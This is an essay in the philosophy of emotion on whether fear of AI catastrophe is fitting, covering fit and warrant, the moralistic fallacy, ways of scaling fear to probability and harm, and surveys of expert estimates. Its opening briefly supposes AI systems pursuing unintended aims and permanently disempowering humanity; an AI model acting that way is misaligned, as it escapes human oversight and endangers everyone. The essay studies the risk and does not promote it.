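# Fitting and unfitting fear in warnings about AI catastrophe

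## What does it mean for fear to fit its object?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could cause a catastrophe and say the prospect is frightening. Critics accuse them of fear-mongering, or frightening people for effect.

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparable and lasting disaster, caused by AI systems or the people using them. Advocates usually warn either that AI systems might become more capable than their makers and pursue aims nobody intended, or that people might use AI to build weapons or seize power. Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from close to zero to above 50 percent.

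Much of the disagreement over warnings about AI catastrophe is about whether fear of one is appropriate, a word that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used in the title of a 2025 speech. Philosophers of emotion distinguish several assessments that the word can express, and the one that matters most here is accuracy. People are afraid of something, and they can be wrong about it. Fear presents its object as dangerous, much as sadness presents its object as a loss, so fear does not fit an object that is harmless. Díaz and Reuter's *Feeling the right way* gives the example of people who fear butterflies, which are not dangerous.

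### Fit, warrant, usefulness and moral worth

Suppose a woman walks past a garden where a large dog is barking behind a fence, and she is afraid. Her fear fits if the dog is dangerous, for example because it bites and the fence has a gap. If the dog is toothless or the fence is sound, her fear does not fit, however natural it is.

Whether her fear is warranted depends on her evidence. If a sign warns of the dog and the gate seems to hang open, but the dog is tame, her fear is warranted even though it does not fit, because the scene looks to her just as it would if the dog were savage. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) makes the same point about someone who, through no fault of their own, falsely believes they have won the lottery. Their joy is reasonable, but there is nothing to be joyful about. Fear can also fit without being warranted. A man who panics at every dog, and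 who has seen neither the sign nor the gate, may be afraid of one that is in fact savage.

Fear can also fit its object without being useful. The woman's fear helps her if it makes her cross the road, but harms her if it makes her run and the dog gives chase. If she is holding the hand of a small child who would catch her fear, it may be morally better for her not to feel it. The fear still fits in each case, because there is a gap in the fence.

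Ordinary speakers seem to take fit into account even when they are only describing what somebody feels. Díaz and Reuter gave 239 online participants a story about a man, Tom, who begins to tremble and sweat and starts walking fast. For about half of the readers, the cause was a big, unleashed pit bull that followed him. For the rest, it was a little poodle on a leash, wagging its tail. Although Tom's symptoms were the same, readers' average agreement that he was afraid, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.68 with the pit bull and 5.39 with the poodle. Only 2 of the 120 readers of the pit bull story did not say he was afraid, compared with 31 of the 119 who read about the poodle. Most people still called the man with the poodle afraid, so most people count unfitting fear as fear. But if the effect carries over to public argument, a listener who thinks AI is harmless will be more likely to doubt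 that a frightened advocate is frightened at all. That may be one reason people are so quick to accuse advocates of fear-mongering.

### The moralistic fallacy

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue for separating the question of whether an emotion fits its object from the question of whether it is morally right to feel it. The fallacy is to infer that an emotion does not fit from the claim that it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, recounts one of their examples. A widowed parent may have a moral reason not to grieve, because the grief will harm the children, but it does not follow that the death is not sad. D'Arms gave another example in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. Someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound should not feel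 disgust, for the soldier's sake, but this does not make the wound any less disgusting.

The argument behind the examples rests on a comparison between fear and belief. A belief is false when the world is not as the believer takes it to be, and any harm caused by holding it does not make it false. Likewise, fear of a thing is inaccurate when the thing is not dangerous. Being cruel or cowardly does not make the fear inaccurate, because those are facts about the feeling and not about the thing. Yao points out that D'Arms and Jacobson present two mistakes as one. The first is to think that a fear's badness makes it inaccurate, and the second is to treat its badness as evidence that it is inaccurate.

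Arguments from usefulness fail for the same reason. Philosophers illustrate this with a demon who threatens to kill you unless you value a saucer of mud. You might do well to value the mud, if you could, but the threat does not make it valuable. Howard and Rowland explain in *Fittingness* that such considerations are now called reasons of the wrong kind.

Both sides of the dispute about AI can commit this fallacy. A critic may argue that fear makes citizens despair or legislators write bad laws. That is a reason not to spread fear, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Likewise, an advocate's argument that only fear will move governments doesn't show that there is anything to fear. If a company stands to gain from alarm about its own products, that is a reason to check its claims, but the products may still be dangerous.

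Yao thinks that D'Arms and Jacobson claim too much. She accepts their argument where the moral objection to an emotion concerns its consequences or a duty not to feel it. But a tradition going back to Aristotle assesses emotions by what a person of good character would feel. Such a person sees things as they are and cares about the right things, so for Yao feeling accurately is a moral achievement as well as an epistemic one. On this view, one can legitimately argue that a virtuous person would not be afraid of something and that fear of it is therefore inaccurate.

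D'Arms and Jacobson had anticipated the proposal. They describe a brave warrior before a battle that must not be lost, whose fear could not help in fighting well. They think it best to say that the warrior is unafraid although the situation is fearsome, so virtue calls for avoiding a fitting emotion. According to *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of their later book of that name, they still hold that virtue is not a standard of fit, because virtuous people will not fear everything that is fearsome. This disagreement matters little to the AI dispute, because "fear makes for bad policy" is an argument from consequences, and Yao concedes that such arguments do not bear on whether a fear is accurate.

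### Shape and size

An emotion can be directed at the right sort of thing and still be too strong or too weak. D'Arms and Jacobson call these two aspects of fit shape and size. According to Howard and Rowland, an emotion fits in shape when its object has the quality that emotions of that type respond to, and in size when its intensity is in proportion to the degree of that quality. Terror of a bad-tempered terrier fits in shape but is too strong to fit in size. Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* treats proportionality as a condition on every fitting emotion. This rules out reactions that are too weak as well as those that are too strong, so slight shame about a very shameful act does not fit either. Mason allows that a range of strengths may often be proportionate.

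It helps to know whether a critic of AI warnings is attacking the shape of the fear or its size. Someone who calls AI catastrophe science fiction denies that there is any danger, and so rejects the shape. Someone who says that advocates exaggerate accepts that there is some danger and objects to the size. This second critic has not shown that people should be calm. An advocate who establishes some risk has also not shown that people should be terrified, and it is a hard question how strong a fear a given probability of extinction merits.

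Whether fear fits its object in shape depends on what counts as a danger. Blatter defines the object of fear as a probability of harm to something valued, greater than zero and less than one. AI catastrophe meets that condition, since hardly anyone claims to be certain either way, which leaves only the fear's size to argue about. But cherries meet it too. One can choke on a cherry, as D'Arms remarks in the interview with Scarantino, but eating cherries is not dangerous. A danger has to be sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad, and D'Arms doubts that anything apart from our own capacity for fear explains why we draw such a line. He imagines a rational alien without emotions, which would understand harms and their probabilities and adjust its actions smoothly to both. It would be puzzled by creatures who call some part of that scale dangerous.

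D'Arms concludes that to call something dangerous is to say that it merits fear. For example, people may agree on how likely children are to get a concussion from heading the ball in soccer, and on how bad a concussion is, and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. If D'Arms is right, two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand could still disagree about whether it merits fear, and their disagreement would be about the standards for fear rather than about AI.

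Blatter objects that if "frightening" means "an appropriate object of fear", saying that fear fits what is frightening is trivial, and nobody can use the definition to decide whether to be afraid. A definition in terms of harm and probability gives people who disagree something to investigate, but D'Arms's account better explains why they might investigate it thoroughly and still disagree.

Blatter also shows that fit and warrant are harder to separate than the dog example suggests. An investor's broker calls to say that the stock market has just crashed, and the investor's phone dies before the broker can say more. The investor is afraid of having lost everything, and this fear is surely warranted. But the money is already either gone or safe, and the investor knows there is no remaining chance of losing it in this crash.

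If fear fits only where there is an objective chance of harm, a real tendency in the world toward a bad outcome, then the investor knows that the fear cannot fit. On the usual definition, an emotion is warranted when one is justified in thinking that it fits, so the fear is not warranted either, which is absurd. If fear instead fits wherever the evidence makes some degree of belief in the harm reasonable, the investor's fear fits, but fit and warrant become the same thing. Blatter responds by giving up the usual definition of warrant and explaining fit in terms of an idealized form of warrant.

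Some fears about AI resemble the investor's. Whether a certain way of training AI systems produces ones that would do great harm may already be settled by how such training works, even though nobody yet knows the answer. Neither advocates nor critics can directly show whether the danger exists, but both can argue about the evidence. Disputes over present warnings are therefore largely about whether the evidence warrants fear, even when the parties talk as though they could see whether the fear fits.

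### What fit consists in

The comparison with belief suggests that for an emotion to fit its object is for it to represent that object correctly. This theory is popular, and Mason grants its main attraction, that it explains an obscure relation by a more familiar one. Its chief rival holds that an emotion fits when its object merits it, as an admirable effort merits admiration, and that meriting a response takes more than being correctly represented by it. Howard and Rowland introduce fit in terms of merit. They note that some philosophers also count actions as fitting or unfitting, which would be odd if fit were correct representation, since many actions represent nothing.

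Mason raises a different objection, about proportionality. Tony fears something mildly dangerous, and his fear accurately represents it as mildly dangerous. But he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away, so his fear is still out of proportion. Mason infers that a fitting emotion must represent its object accurately, and that reasons of the right kind must also support what the emotion moves the person to do. D'Arms has suggested a reply on behalf of the representational theory. On the account he and Jacobson favor, the whole syndrome of dread, attention and urge to escape appraises the object as dangerous, rather than any separate component of it. A fear as consuming as Tony's would then be an inaccurate appraisal.

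For AI warnings, the choice between correctness and merit makes little difference. On both theories, whether fear fits depends on the danger, not on whether the fear has good or bad consequences. But it does matter what counts as part of a fear's strength. A listener might estimate the risk accurately after a warning and still be unable to think about anything else for a month. If fear were only a representation, and the distraction one of its effects, there would be nothing wrong with the fear itself. Mason and D'Arms can both say that the fear is too strong. This seems right, because it is what people ordinarily mean when they say something is not *that* frightening.

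Pál-Wallin's more radical proposal, in the doctoral thesis *Affective Engagement*, would make more difference. Pál-Wallin denies that emotions are representations and treats them as ways of engaging with the world through which people express what they care about. On this view, whether an emotion fits depends on the person who has it, so two people could agree on every fact about AI and yet one person's fear might fit while the other's did not. Extinction is perhaps the case where this matters least, because it would destroy nearly everything that anybody cares about.

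Finally, someone may accept that the danger is real and feel nothing. Fritz, in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, argues that the fittingness of an attitude is sometimes like a demand to have it and sometimes more like a permission, and that a lack of emotion, which he calls apathy, can also be fitting or unfitting. An advocate who says only that her own fear is fitting needs to show only the permission-like kind of fittingness. If she tells a calm audience that they ought to be afraid, she needs to show the demand-like kind, and proving that the danger is real may not be enough.

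## How much fear does an uncertain catastrophe call for?

Someone who accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe still has to work out how frightened to be. As Mason states the proportionality condition, an emotion of a given strength is fitting only if its object merits that emotion to a degree proportional to the strength. Fear is therefore fitting only if its object is dangerous, and stronger fear requires greater danger. Applying the condition requires a way to measure the danger and a way to match amounts of danger to strengths of fear.

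As Tony's case showed, the strength of a fear includes how much it holds a person's attention and makes them want to escape. Mason is writing about episodes of emotion, not standing dispositions. A researcher may have feared AI for ten years, but she is likely to feel afraid only when the subject comes up, and the condition covers only those occasions.

Blatter's definition of danger as a probability of harm to something valued is a useful start. On this definition, danger depends on how likely the harm is and how much of value it would destroy. Blatter gives no rule for combining the two, but does say that fear does not fit a harm that is practically impossible. Fear also does not fit a harm that is certain. A loss that has already happened calls for sadness, and a certain future harm calls for dread or despair. On this view, an advocate who is quite sure that AI will kill everyone should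 feel something other than fear.

The probability of harm is often the product of two others. Blatter discusses a proposal by Davide Bordini and Giuliano Torrengo, who think of a danger as something that generates a probability of harm. For the investor whose phone died, one would multiply the probability that the market crashed by the probability that a crash would ruin them. For AI, one might multiply the probability that somebody builds systems more capable than people by the probability that such systems would then cause a catastrophe. If these are 40 percent and 5 percent, the product is 2 percent. Someone who puts them at 4 percent and 50 percent also gets 2 percent, but has a rather different worry, because they think such systems are less likely to be built but more likely to cause a catastrophe if they are.

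### Three ways to scale fear

The simplest way to combine probability and loss is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. Muir and Greenberg (2020), in a guide for people troubled by anxious thoughts, recommend that readers estimate the expected value of the situation that worries them. This works well for ordinary dangers. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, imagines that somebody has entered you, against your will, in a lottery with a thousand slips of paper. If your slip is drawn, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. A one-in-a-thousand chance of three months in solitary confinement has the same expected loss as about two hours there. Fritz thinks that some anxiety is fitting, and that some would still be fitting if there were 100,000 slips, when the expected loss falls to little more than a minute. Multiplying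 supports the same conclusion, because the expected loss gets smaller as slips are added but never reaches zero.

Even a tiny chance of extinction has a large expected loss. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone in a city of 80,000. If one also counts the people who would have lived later, even smaller chances have large expected losses. For example, if the future would otherwise hold a thousand times as many people as are alive today, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction also has an expected loss of about 8,000 lives.

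There is a limit to how afraid a person can be. If the possible loss of a city already merits fear near that limit, then a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance merit practically the same fear. The likelihood of an AI catastrophe would then have practically no bearing on how frightened anyone should be. The same reasoning would justify near-maximal fear of asteroids, and of any story about the end of the world that nobody can completely rule out.

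Reserving the greatest possible fear for certain extinction and shrinking all other fears in proportion does not rescue the scale. A savage dog with a one-in-ten chance of killing you would then merit about a billionth of one percent of the maximum. Nobody could feel a fear that small, and it is absurd to say that the dog merits no more. Expected loss may still be a good guide to how much governments should spend on prevention, because money can be divided much more finely than fear.

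Fritz offers a partial remedy. On one version of his view, a bad outcome merits anxiety only if the evidence makes it rational to suspend judgment about whether it will happen. The evidence doesn't settle whether a lottery ticket will win, however long the odds, but Fritz can rationally believe that Bigfoot will not murder him tonight. People who call AI catastrophe science fiction in effect treat it like the Bigfoot case, which is hard to defend when some of the people who study the question give it a substantial probability. The remedy doesn't help with asteroids, because the evidence leaves a tiny chance of a catastrophic impact, and multiplying that chance by the harm still gives an enormous danger.

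Two cases from Fritz count against a second possibility, that fear should depend only on probability once a harm is serious enough. People talk this way when they dismiss a danger as a long shot, and on this view a one-in-a-million chance of extinction merits hardly any fear. Fritz imagines feeling a very slight twinge of anxiety when his niece, running carelessly around a playground, is likely to stub her toe. He then imagines feeling the same twinge on first learning that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster. The second reaction is too weak, even if the stubbed toe is more likely.

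A defender of the scale could reply that a stubbed toe is not a serious harm, and apply it only to deaths. But a 2 percent chance of dying in an operation would then merit the same fear as a 2 percent chance that everybody dies, because the scale doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

The remaining option is a measure that rises with the size of the loss but levels off. Money works this way for most people, who would gain more from their first thousand dollars than from their hundredth thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that a first death counts as one unit of badness and that every tenfold increase in deaths adds one more. A hundred deaths then count as three units, and eight billion as about eleven. Multiplying these units by the probability of the loss gives the size of the danger. The table compares four dangers on this measure, taking a one-in-ten chance of a single death as 1 and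 leaving out future generations.

| Danger | Probability times loss | Probability alone | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten chance of one death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| One-in-a-million chance of extinction | 80,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| One-in-ten chance of extinction | 8 billion | 1 | 11 |

The last column looks the most sensible, but I chose the curve precisely because it would.

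If a scale of danger stopped rising after a hundred deaths, a one-in-ten chance of extinction would count as no worse than a one-in-ten chance of a bus crash that kills a hundred people. Fritz finds the same difficulty with a threshold below which anxiety is optional. He grants that the threshold would depend on both badness and probability, but insists that its defender must give a principled reason for putting it in one place rather than another.

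The limits of human feeling explain why people do not feel more fear, not how much fear the danger merits. Nobody can be eight billion times as frightened as they would be of one death, but Fritz points out that other standards also require more than people can manage. It is also implausible that each further death matters less, because the last victim loses as much as the first. With extinction the final deaths may even matter more, because they also end the possibility of anyone living later. The amount of fear that is fitting should therefore not have almost stopped rising by that point.

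A better reason comes from Blatter's definition, under which the harm must be to something valued. Most people care a great deal about a few others and some projects, and much less about everybody else. As a catastrophe grows, the danger to a particular person could therefore level off roughly where it reaches people they care little about. The size of the danger would then depend on who is afraid, and some will find it hard to accept that a callous person has less to fear from extinction than a kind one. Blatter could reply that we can ask not only whether people have the facts right but also whether they value what they ought to, and by that standard the callous person's mild fear may be too weak.

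### A yearly risk of death

Comparing the danger with a person's ordinary yearly risk of dying makes the choice of scale less abstract. If the chance of extinction within ten years is P and the yearly chance q is constant, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − q)^10 = 1 − P, so q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10). Real dangers from AI would probably vary from year to year, but assuming a constant risk gives a yearly figure for the comparison.

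In official US life tables, a 40-year-old has roughly a 0.2 percent chance of dying within the year. The risk is higher for men than for women.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Constant yearly risk | Compared with a 40-year-old's ordinary risk | Expected deaths in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | About the same | 16 million |
| 10% | 1.05% | About 5 times | 84 million |
| 50% | 6.7% | About 33 times | 540 million |

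If a 40-year-old considers only her own death, the 2 percent estimate is not very alarming. It doubles her chance of dying this year to about that of a 50-year-old, and turning 50 does not usually terrify people. Even the 50 percent estimate gives her roughly the yearly risk of someone in their early eighties, and many people that age are fairly calm about that risk.

This comparison assumes that ordinary calm about death fits the danger, but Fritz's argument suggests that it may not. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of three months in solitary confinement merits some anxiety, a two-in-a-thousand chance of death surely merits more. He would explain people's calm by saying that feeling all the anxiety that fits is bad for them. He argues that almost everyone faces a standing conflict between fitting anxiety and prudent anxiety, because life contains so many bad outcomes that nobody can rule out.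 So a 40-year-old's calm may reflect good sense about what to dwell on rather than how much danger she is in.

The verdict changes when she considers other people. Her ten-year-old's ordinary chance of dying this year is about one in ten thousand, so a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 percent, which only doubled her own risk, multiplies the child's by about twenty. Across the whole population, the expected toll is 16 million deaths in the first year, compared with the roughly 60 million people who die annually from all causes. At the 10 percent estimate, the expected toll exceeds that total.

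Someone who fears dying at 40 may take comfort in the thought that her children will grow up and others will continue her work. Extinction removes that comfort because it leaves no survivors. Philosophers disagree about whether it also matters that people who would have been born never will be. If it does, the loss could be many times larger. Two people who both accept the 2 percent estimate could reasonably disagree about how frightening it is if one is thinking about her own life expectancy and the other about the end of human history.

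The choice of scale also determines how much disputes over probability matter. Moving from a 2 percent estimate to a 50 percent one makes the yearly risk about 33 times greater. Moving from one death to eight billion makes the danger eight billion times greater if fear follows expected loss, but only eleven times greater on the illustrative curve, which levels off. Whose estimate one uses therefore matters a great deal on that curve and hardly at all on the expected-loss scale.

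### Imminence and control

Two dangers can be equally likely and equally bad even if one is a week away and the other might come at any time in the next decade. Most people would think the nearer one merits more fear. Multiplying probability by loss cannot explain this. Mason quotes a definition from D'Arms and Jacobson that explains it better, on which a dangerous thing merits one's "complete and immediate attention". A catastrophe that may come within ten years could merit a large share of someone's attention without meriting all of it today.

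Fritz's hospital example suggests that how anxious it is fitting to be depends partly on how near the outcome is. Someone you love has had an operation that is equally likely to turn out very well or disastrously, and you will learn the result just after midnight. Fritz thinks it entirely fitting to be more anxious at midnight than at noon, though neither the odds nor the stakes have changed. The same reasoning could defend a modest level of worry about AI, as long as the worry grows when the danger gets closer, but that is difficult if nobody can tell how close the danger is.

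Time can also weaken an emotion without changing a person's judgment. In Mason's example, resentment at a minor offense may have faded after ten years, although the person sees the offense as clearly as before. Something similar probably happens to people who have worried about AI for a long time, so their calm is weak evidence that they have lowered their estimates of the risk.

It is less clear that a lack of control makes any difference. Most people can do very little about AI catastrophe, and critics sometimes ask what the point of worrying is. In the hospital example, the operation is over and worrying cannot help. Fritz also imagines watching through an unbreakable transparent barrier as a child plays with a toy that has a 5 percent chance of blinding the child in one eye. Anxiety fits in both cases, and he thinks that someone who watched the child with complete calm would be reacting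 wrongly. A fear's uselessness is the wrong kind of reason to say that it does not fit, like the threat from the demon with the saucer of mud.

According to Blatter, people who fear something they cannot change still feel a strong urge to act, and that urge becomes a need to find out. Someone who fears that their mother was on a plane that has crashed, for example, needs to know whether she was aboard. For many people who hear warnings about AI, finding out more is the most practical thing their fear could move them to do.

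### Fear or anxiety?

That urge to find out is a reason to think that anxiety may fit better than fear when we don't know whether a threat exists. Muir and Greenberg note that psychologists disagree about how the two are related. Some treat anxiety as a kind of fear, partway along a scale from trepidation to terror. Others define fear as a response to an immediate threat and anxiety as the anticipation of a future one. A guest on WBUR's radio discussion *Why anxiety is good for you even though it feels bad* (2023) takes the second view, saying that a snake about to bite causes fear, which signals "certain and present danger", whereas the thought that there might be a snake on tomorrow's walk makes us anxious.

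This conflicts less than it seems to with Blatter, for whom fear needs uncertainty and a certain future harm calls for dread, because the source of a danger can be certain while the harm is not. A walker who meets a snake knows it is there but not whether it will bite before she can step back, while someone planning tomorrow's walk does not know whether there will be a snake at all. So fear suits a danger whose source is plainly present but whose harm is still uncertain, and anxiety suits one whose source is itself in doubt.

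Kurth's *The Anxious Mind* (2018) describes anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", a threat or challenge whose potential is unclear, and rejects the idea that it is just a form of fear. Anxiety makes people cautious and prompts them to gather information. Kurth's example is Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has performed more than 400 brain operations and still gets anxious during them. When deciding whether to remove more of a tumor, at the risk of damaging healthy tissue, Marsh takes growing anxiety as a sign to stop.

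Kurth also distinguishes anxiety about something specific from an anxious mood, which has no definite object and makes people readier to see threats everywhere. A listener in such a mood may find a warning about AI more frightening than the evidence justifies. Whether vague gloom about the future is fitting is also hard to judge, because there is no particular danger to compare it with. In *Eco-anxiety*, Kurth and Pihkala (2022) review research on emotions about ecological crises and conclude that the term "eco-anxiety" may cover a family of distinct emotions. Worry about AI is probably just as mixed, since people who say that AI frightens them may be thinking of their jobs rather than extinction.

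On Kurth's account, anxiety seems the better fit for most people's uncertainty about AI catastrophe. It is an open question whether anyone will build the systems that advocates worry about, and whether those systems would be dangerous. Caution and inquiry are sensible responses to both questions. Fear in the narrower sense suits someone who believes that a dangerous system already exists and wonders only whether it will do harm. Anxiety need not be milder than fear, since someone waiting outside an operating room can fittingly be very anxious.

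### One strength or a range

None of this yields a number for how afraid a person should be, and it would be surprising if it did. Mason's view that a range of strengths may be proportionate is more plausible, partly because fear can be strong in different ways. Someone who thinks about AI often but feels little urge to act may be responding to the danger about as well as someone who rarely thinks about it but feels a strong urge to act when they do.

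The width of the range may depend on what makes a fear fitting. If a fear is fitting when it represents a danger accurately, it is probably unfitting whenever it represents the danger as even slightly greater or smaller than it is. Naar argues instead, in *The Fittingness of Emotions*, that to call an emotion fitting is to say that certain considerations count in its favor. Considerations can favor moderate worry over both panic and indifference without favoring one exact degree of worry, so Naar's view leaves more room for a range.

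The range still has limits, and Fritz argues that there must be a lower one as well as an upper one. Nearly everyone agrees that anxiety can be too strong for its object. If it could never be too weak, even the faintest twinge would fit any danger, and it would be strange for an emotion to have an upper limit but no lower one. Someone who feels nothing also feels too little, because having no reaction to a possible ecological disaster is no better than having a tiny one.

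Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent, and gives it less thought than a delayed flight, has too little fear by any plausible standard. Losing sleep over a one-in-a-million chance is too much fear, unless expected loss is the right measure of danger.

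## Whose estimate of the danger sets the standard?

A critic who calls a warning overblown must be comparing the fear it evokes with some level of danger. That could be the real danger, the danger that the available evidence supports, or the probability and severity of catastrophe that the advocate actually believes in. People rarely say which they mean. An accusation of fear-mongering can mean that the advocate is wrong about the danger or that she doesn't believe what she says, and answering one charge does not answer the other.

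### Can the real danger differ from what the evidence supports?

The actual danger can set the standard for fear of a barking dog. A tame dog may look savage, but anyone can find out whether it is dangerous by meeting it. Nobody can check a catastrophe that has not happened in the same way, so people have only a probability to go on.

Blatter shows why we can't equate the real danger with whatever will actually happen. Someone who knew the whole future would know whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Fear needs uncertainty, so by this standard no fear of any future event would fit. The same problem arises in a deterministic world, where the present already fixes everything that follows.

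Blatter instead defines fear as fitting if, given ideal information, you would be justified in having more than a trivial degree of belief in the harm. He leaves open how much the ideal information should include. If you fear that your mother was in a plane crash, it might include only what someone in your position could find out, such as air-traffic data and weather reports, or it might include every relevant fact that exists at the time, such as whether the plane crashed.

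For AI, the modest version covers published research, safety tests and reports of accidents. The demanding version adds current facts that nobody has worked out, such as whether today's training methods give AI systems aims that their makers did not intend. Someone who had those facts might put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent or at 60 percent, while everyone else's evidence supports 10 percent. So the real danger can differ from the danger that the evidence supports. Someone with those facts would still be uncertain, because the outcome also depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as what governments decide to do.

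Nobody has the missing facts today, so the real danger is more useful as a standard in hindsight. If researchers prove in 2035 that a training method was harmless, they can say that fear of it was warranted but unfitting.

### Four advocates

Imagine four advocates who share the same evidence, which supports a probability of roughly 10 percent that AI will cause a catastrophe.

- Ann believes 10 percent and evokes fear to match.
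- Ben sincerely believes 90 percent and evokes fear to match.
- Cora believes 1 percent but evokes the fear that 90 percent would merit.
- Dev believes 90 percent but evokes only the fear that 10 percent would merit.

The verdicts below are about the fear each advocate evokes in the audience. They assume that a likelier catastrophe merits noticeably more fear, which is not true on the expected-loss scale.

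| Advocate | Judged by the real danger | Judged by the evidence (10%) | Judged by the honest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Fits if the danger is near 10% | In proportion | In proportion |
| Ben | Fits if the danger is near 90% | Too strong | In proportion |
| Cora | Fits if the danger is near 90% | Too strong | Much too strong |
| Dev | Fits if the danger is near 10% | In proportion | Too weak |

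Ben and Cora frighten their audiences equally, as do Ann and Dev, so the two advocates in each pair get the same verdict under any standard that considers only the danger. The honest estimate separates them, but it is a standard for the advocate's conduct, not for the audience's fear. Whether a listener's fear fits depends on the danger, whatever the speaker privately thinks. If the real danger were near 90 percent, the fear Cora's audience felt would be fitting, even though she had tried to make them far more afraid than she thought they should be. Concluding from her dishonesty that there is nothing to fear would be an error close to the moralistic fallacy.

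Ben is honest, but his audience is more frightened than the evidence warrants. He wrongly inferred his 90 percent estimate from the evidence, and everyone who trusts him now shares the mistake.

Dev is harder to judge. His audience is as worried as the evidence warrants, yet he thinks the probability of catastrophe is nine times the one they are responding to. He may be playing down the danger to avoid sounding unhinged. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar accusation against AI executives. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that they choose their words in the press to "sound sensible" and express fear in private. But Dev might be deferring to colleagues who have the same evidence and put the probability much lower. That is defensible if he tells people he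 is doing it.

Whether any of the four manipulates the audience is a separate question that depends on what manipulation is. Listeners deciding how frightened to be should go by the evidence, since they can't know the real danger directly and an advocate can be sincere and still be wrong. Listeners deciding whether to trust the advocate should consider her honest estimate of the danger.

### How far informed estimates differ

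The example's 10 percent is an assumption about what the evidence supports. In reality, the closest thing to such a figure is the estimates informed people give when asked.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed researchers who had published in leading AI venues, using 19,874 addresses. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

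In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the main question, which was how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

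The Forecasting Research Institute also questions people with a record of accurate prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament or were highly accurate in a later public one. In 2022, according to the institute and Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months forecasting threats to humanity. The institute's current panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a world in which AI is still a capable assistant by 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

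| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment, no date | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment, no date | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
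| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |

Ten percent appears twice in the table, for different outcomes. The AI researchers' question includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. The panel's question covers only deaths, and the 10 percent estimate is conditional on rapid progress.

Other uses of the figure differ even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harm over the next five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10 percent chance, unless safeguards improve, of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, an amount a single hurricane can cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability that all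 humans die within a decade above 10 percent. Someone who hears only that experts put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent cannot tell how frightening that risk is.

The estimate also depends on who answers. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies publish less than they used to. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to people choosing to attend.

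Judging how much worry is appropriate is also different from estimating a probability. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next thirty years, 83 percent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Careless survey answers do not fully explain these differences. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their disagreement. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate moved much toward the other's.

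An outsider who gives the two groups equal weight might average their figures and get 10.06 percent, almost exactly the number in the example. But the average would still be about 10 percent if the skeptics had said one in a billion. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 4 and about 1 to 832), gives odds of about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7 percent. Neither method is obviously right, and the fear that the evidence merits could differ about sixfold depending on the choice.

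### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that numbers like these should not guide governments. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions that would show whether their judgment is good. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could later be checked, mostly about the near future.

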